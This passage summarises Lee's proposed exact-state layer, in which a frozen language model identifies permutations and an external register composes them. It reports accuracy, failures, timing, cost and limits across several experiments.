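Lee's main proposal, from November 2026, is an *exact-state layer*, which divides the job between a language model with frozen weights and a small exact calculator. A trained component uses the model's internal vectors to identify the permutation that each event describes, and a register composes the permutations in order by table lookup. Reading one event takes little depth, and all the composing happens outside the model.

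A model of 0.8 billion parameters could not combine two permutations by itself, but with this layer it read every event correctly in all 299 inputs, each with 43,687 events. On a fresh machine it succeeded on 298 of 299 new inputs. In the one failure it misread event 278, so the register was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there on. The second run therefore missed Lee's target of 95 per cent confidence in a success rate above 99 per cent. A larger follow-up, with 472 successes in 473 inputs, just reached it.

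When only a model's text output is available, the model can read the document in short pieces and list the swaps in each for the register to combine. Lee compared this with reasoning on seven models, using five documents of 1,000 room swaps. Two models solved all five by reasoning, and all seven did so with the register. For Sonnet 5.5, the median time fell from 136.1 to 10.4 seconds and the mean cost from 33 to 15 cents per document. Much of the time saved came from reading the pieces at the same time, since reading them one by one would have taken about 83 seconds. The documents had a fixed format, though, and a short program with a regular expression (a simple text-matching rule) solved them all in under a millisecond each.

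The layer can also keep several possible states when a reading is uncertain. In a replay of 24 misreadings, this prevented the system from labelling any wrong state as exact. It also left between 74 and 99.7 per cent of positions in long inputs without an exact state. Lee later found a misreading that the system had made with high confidence, which this rule cannot catch.

Free-form text is harder to read. On 500 comments from software issue trackers, a model adapted to the task identified the recorded change 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 per cent for a method that used only how common each value was. On 150 questions about long conversations, using the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7 to 86.0 per cent.
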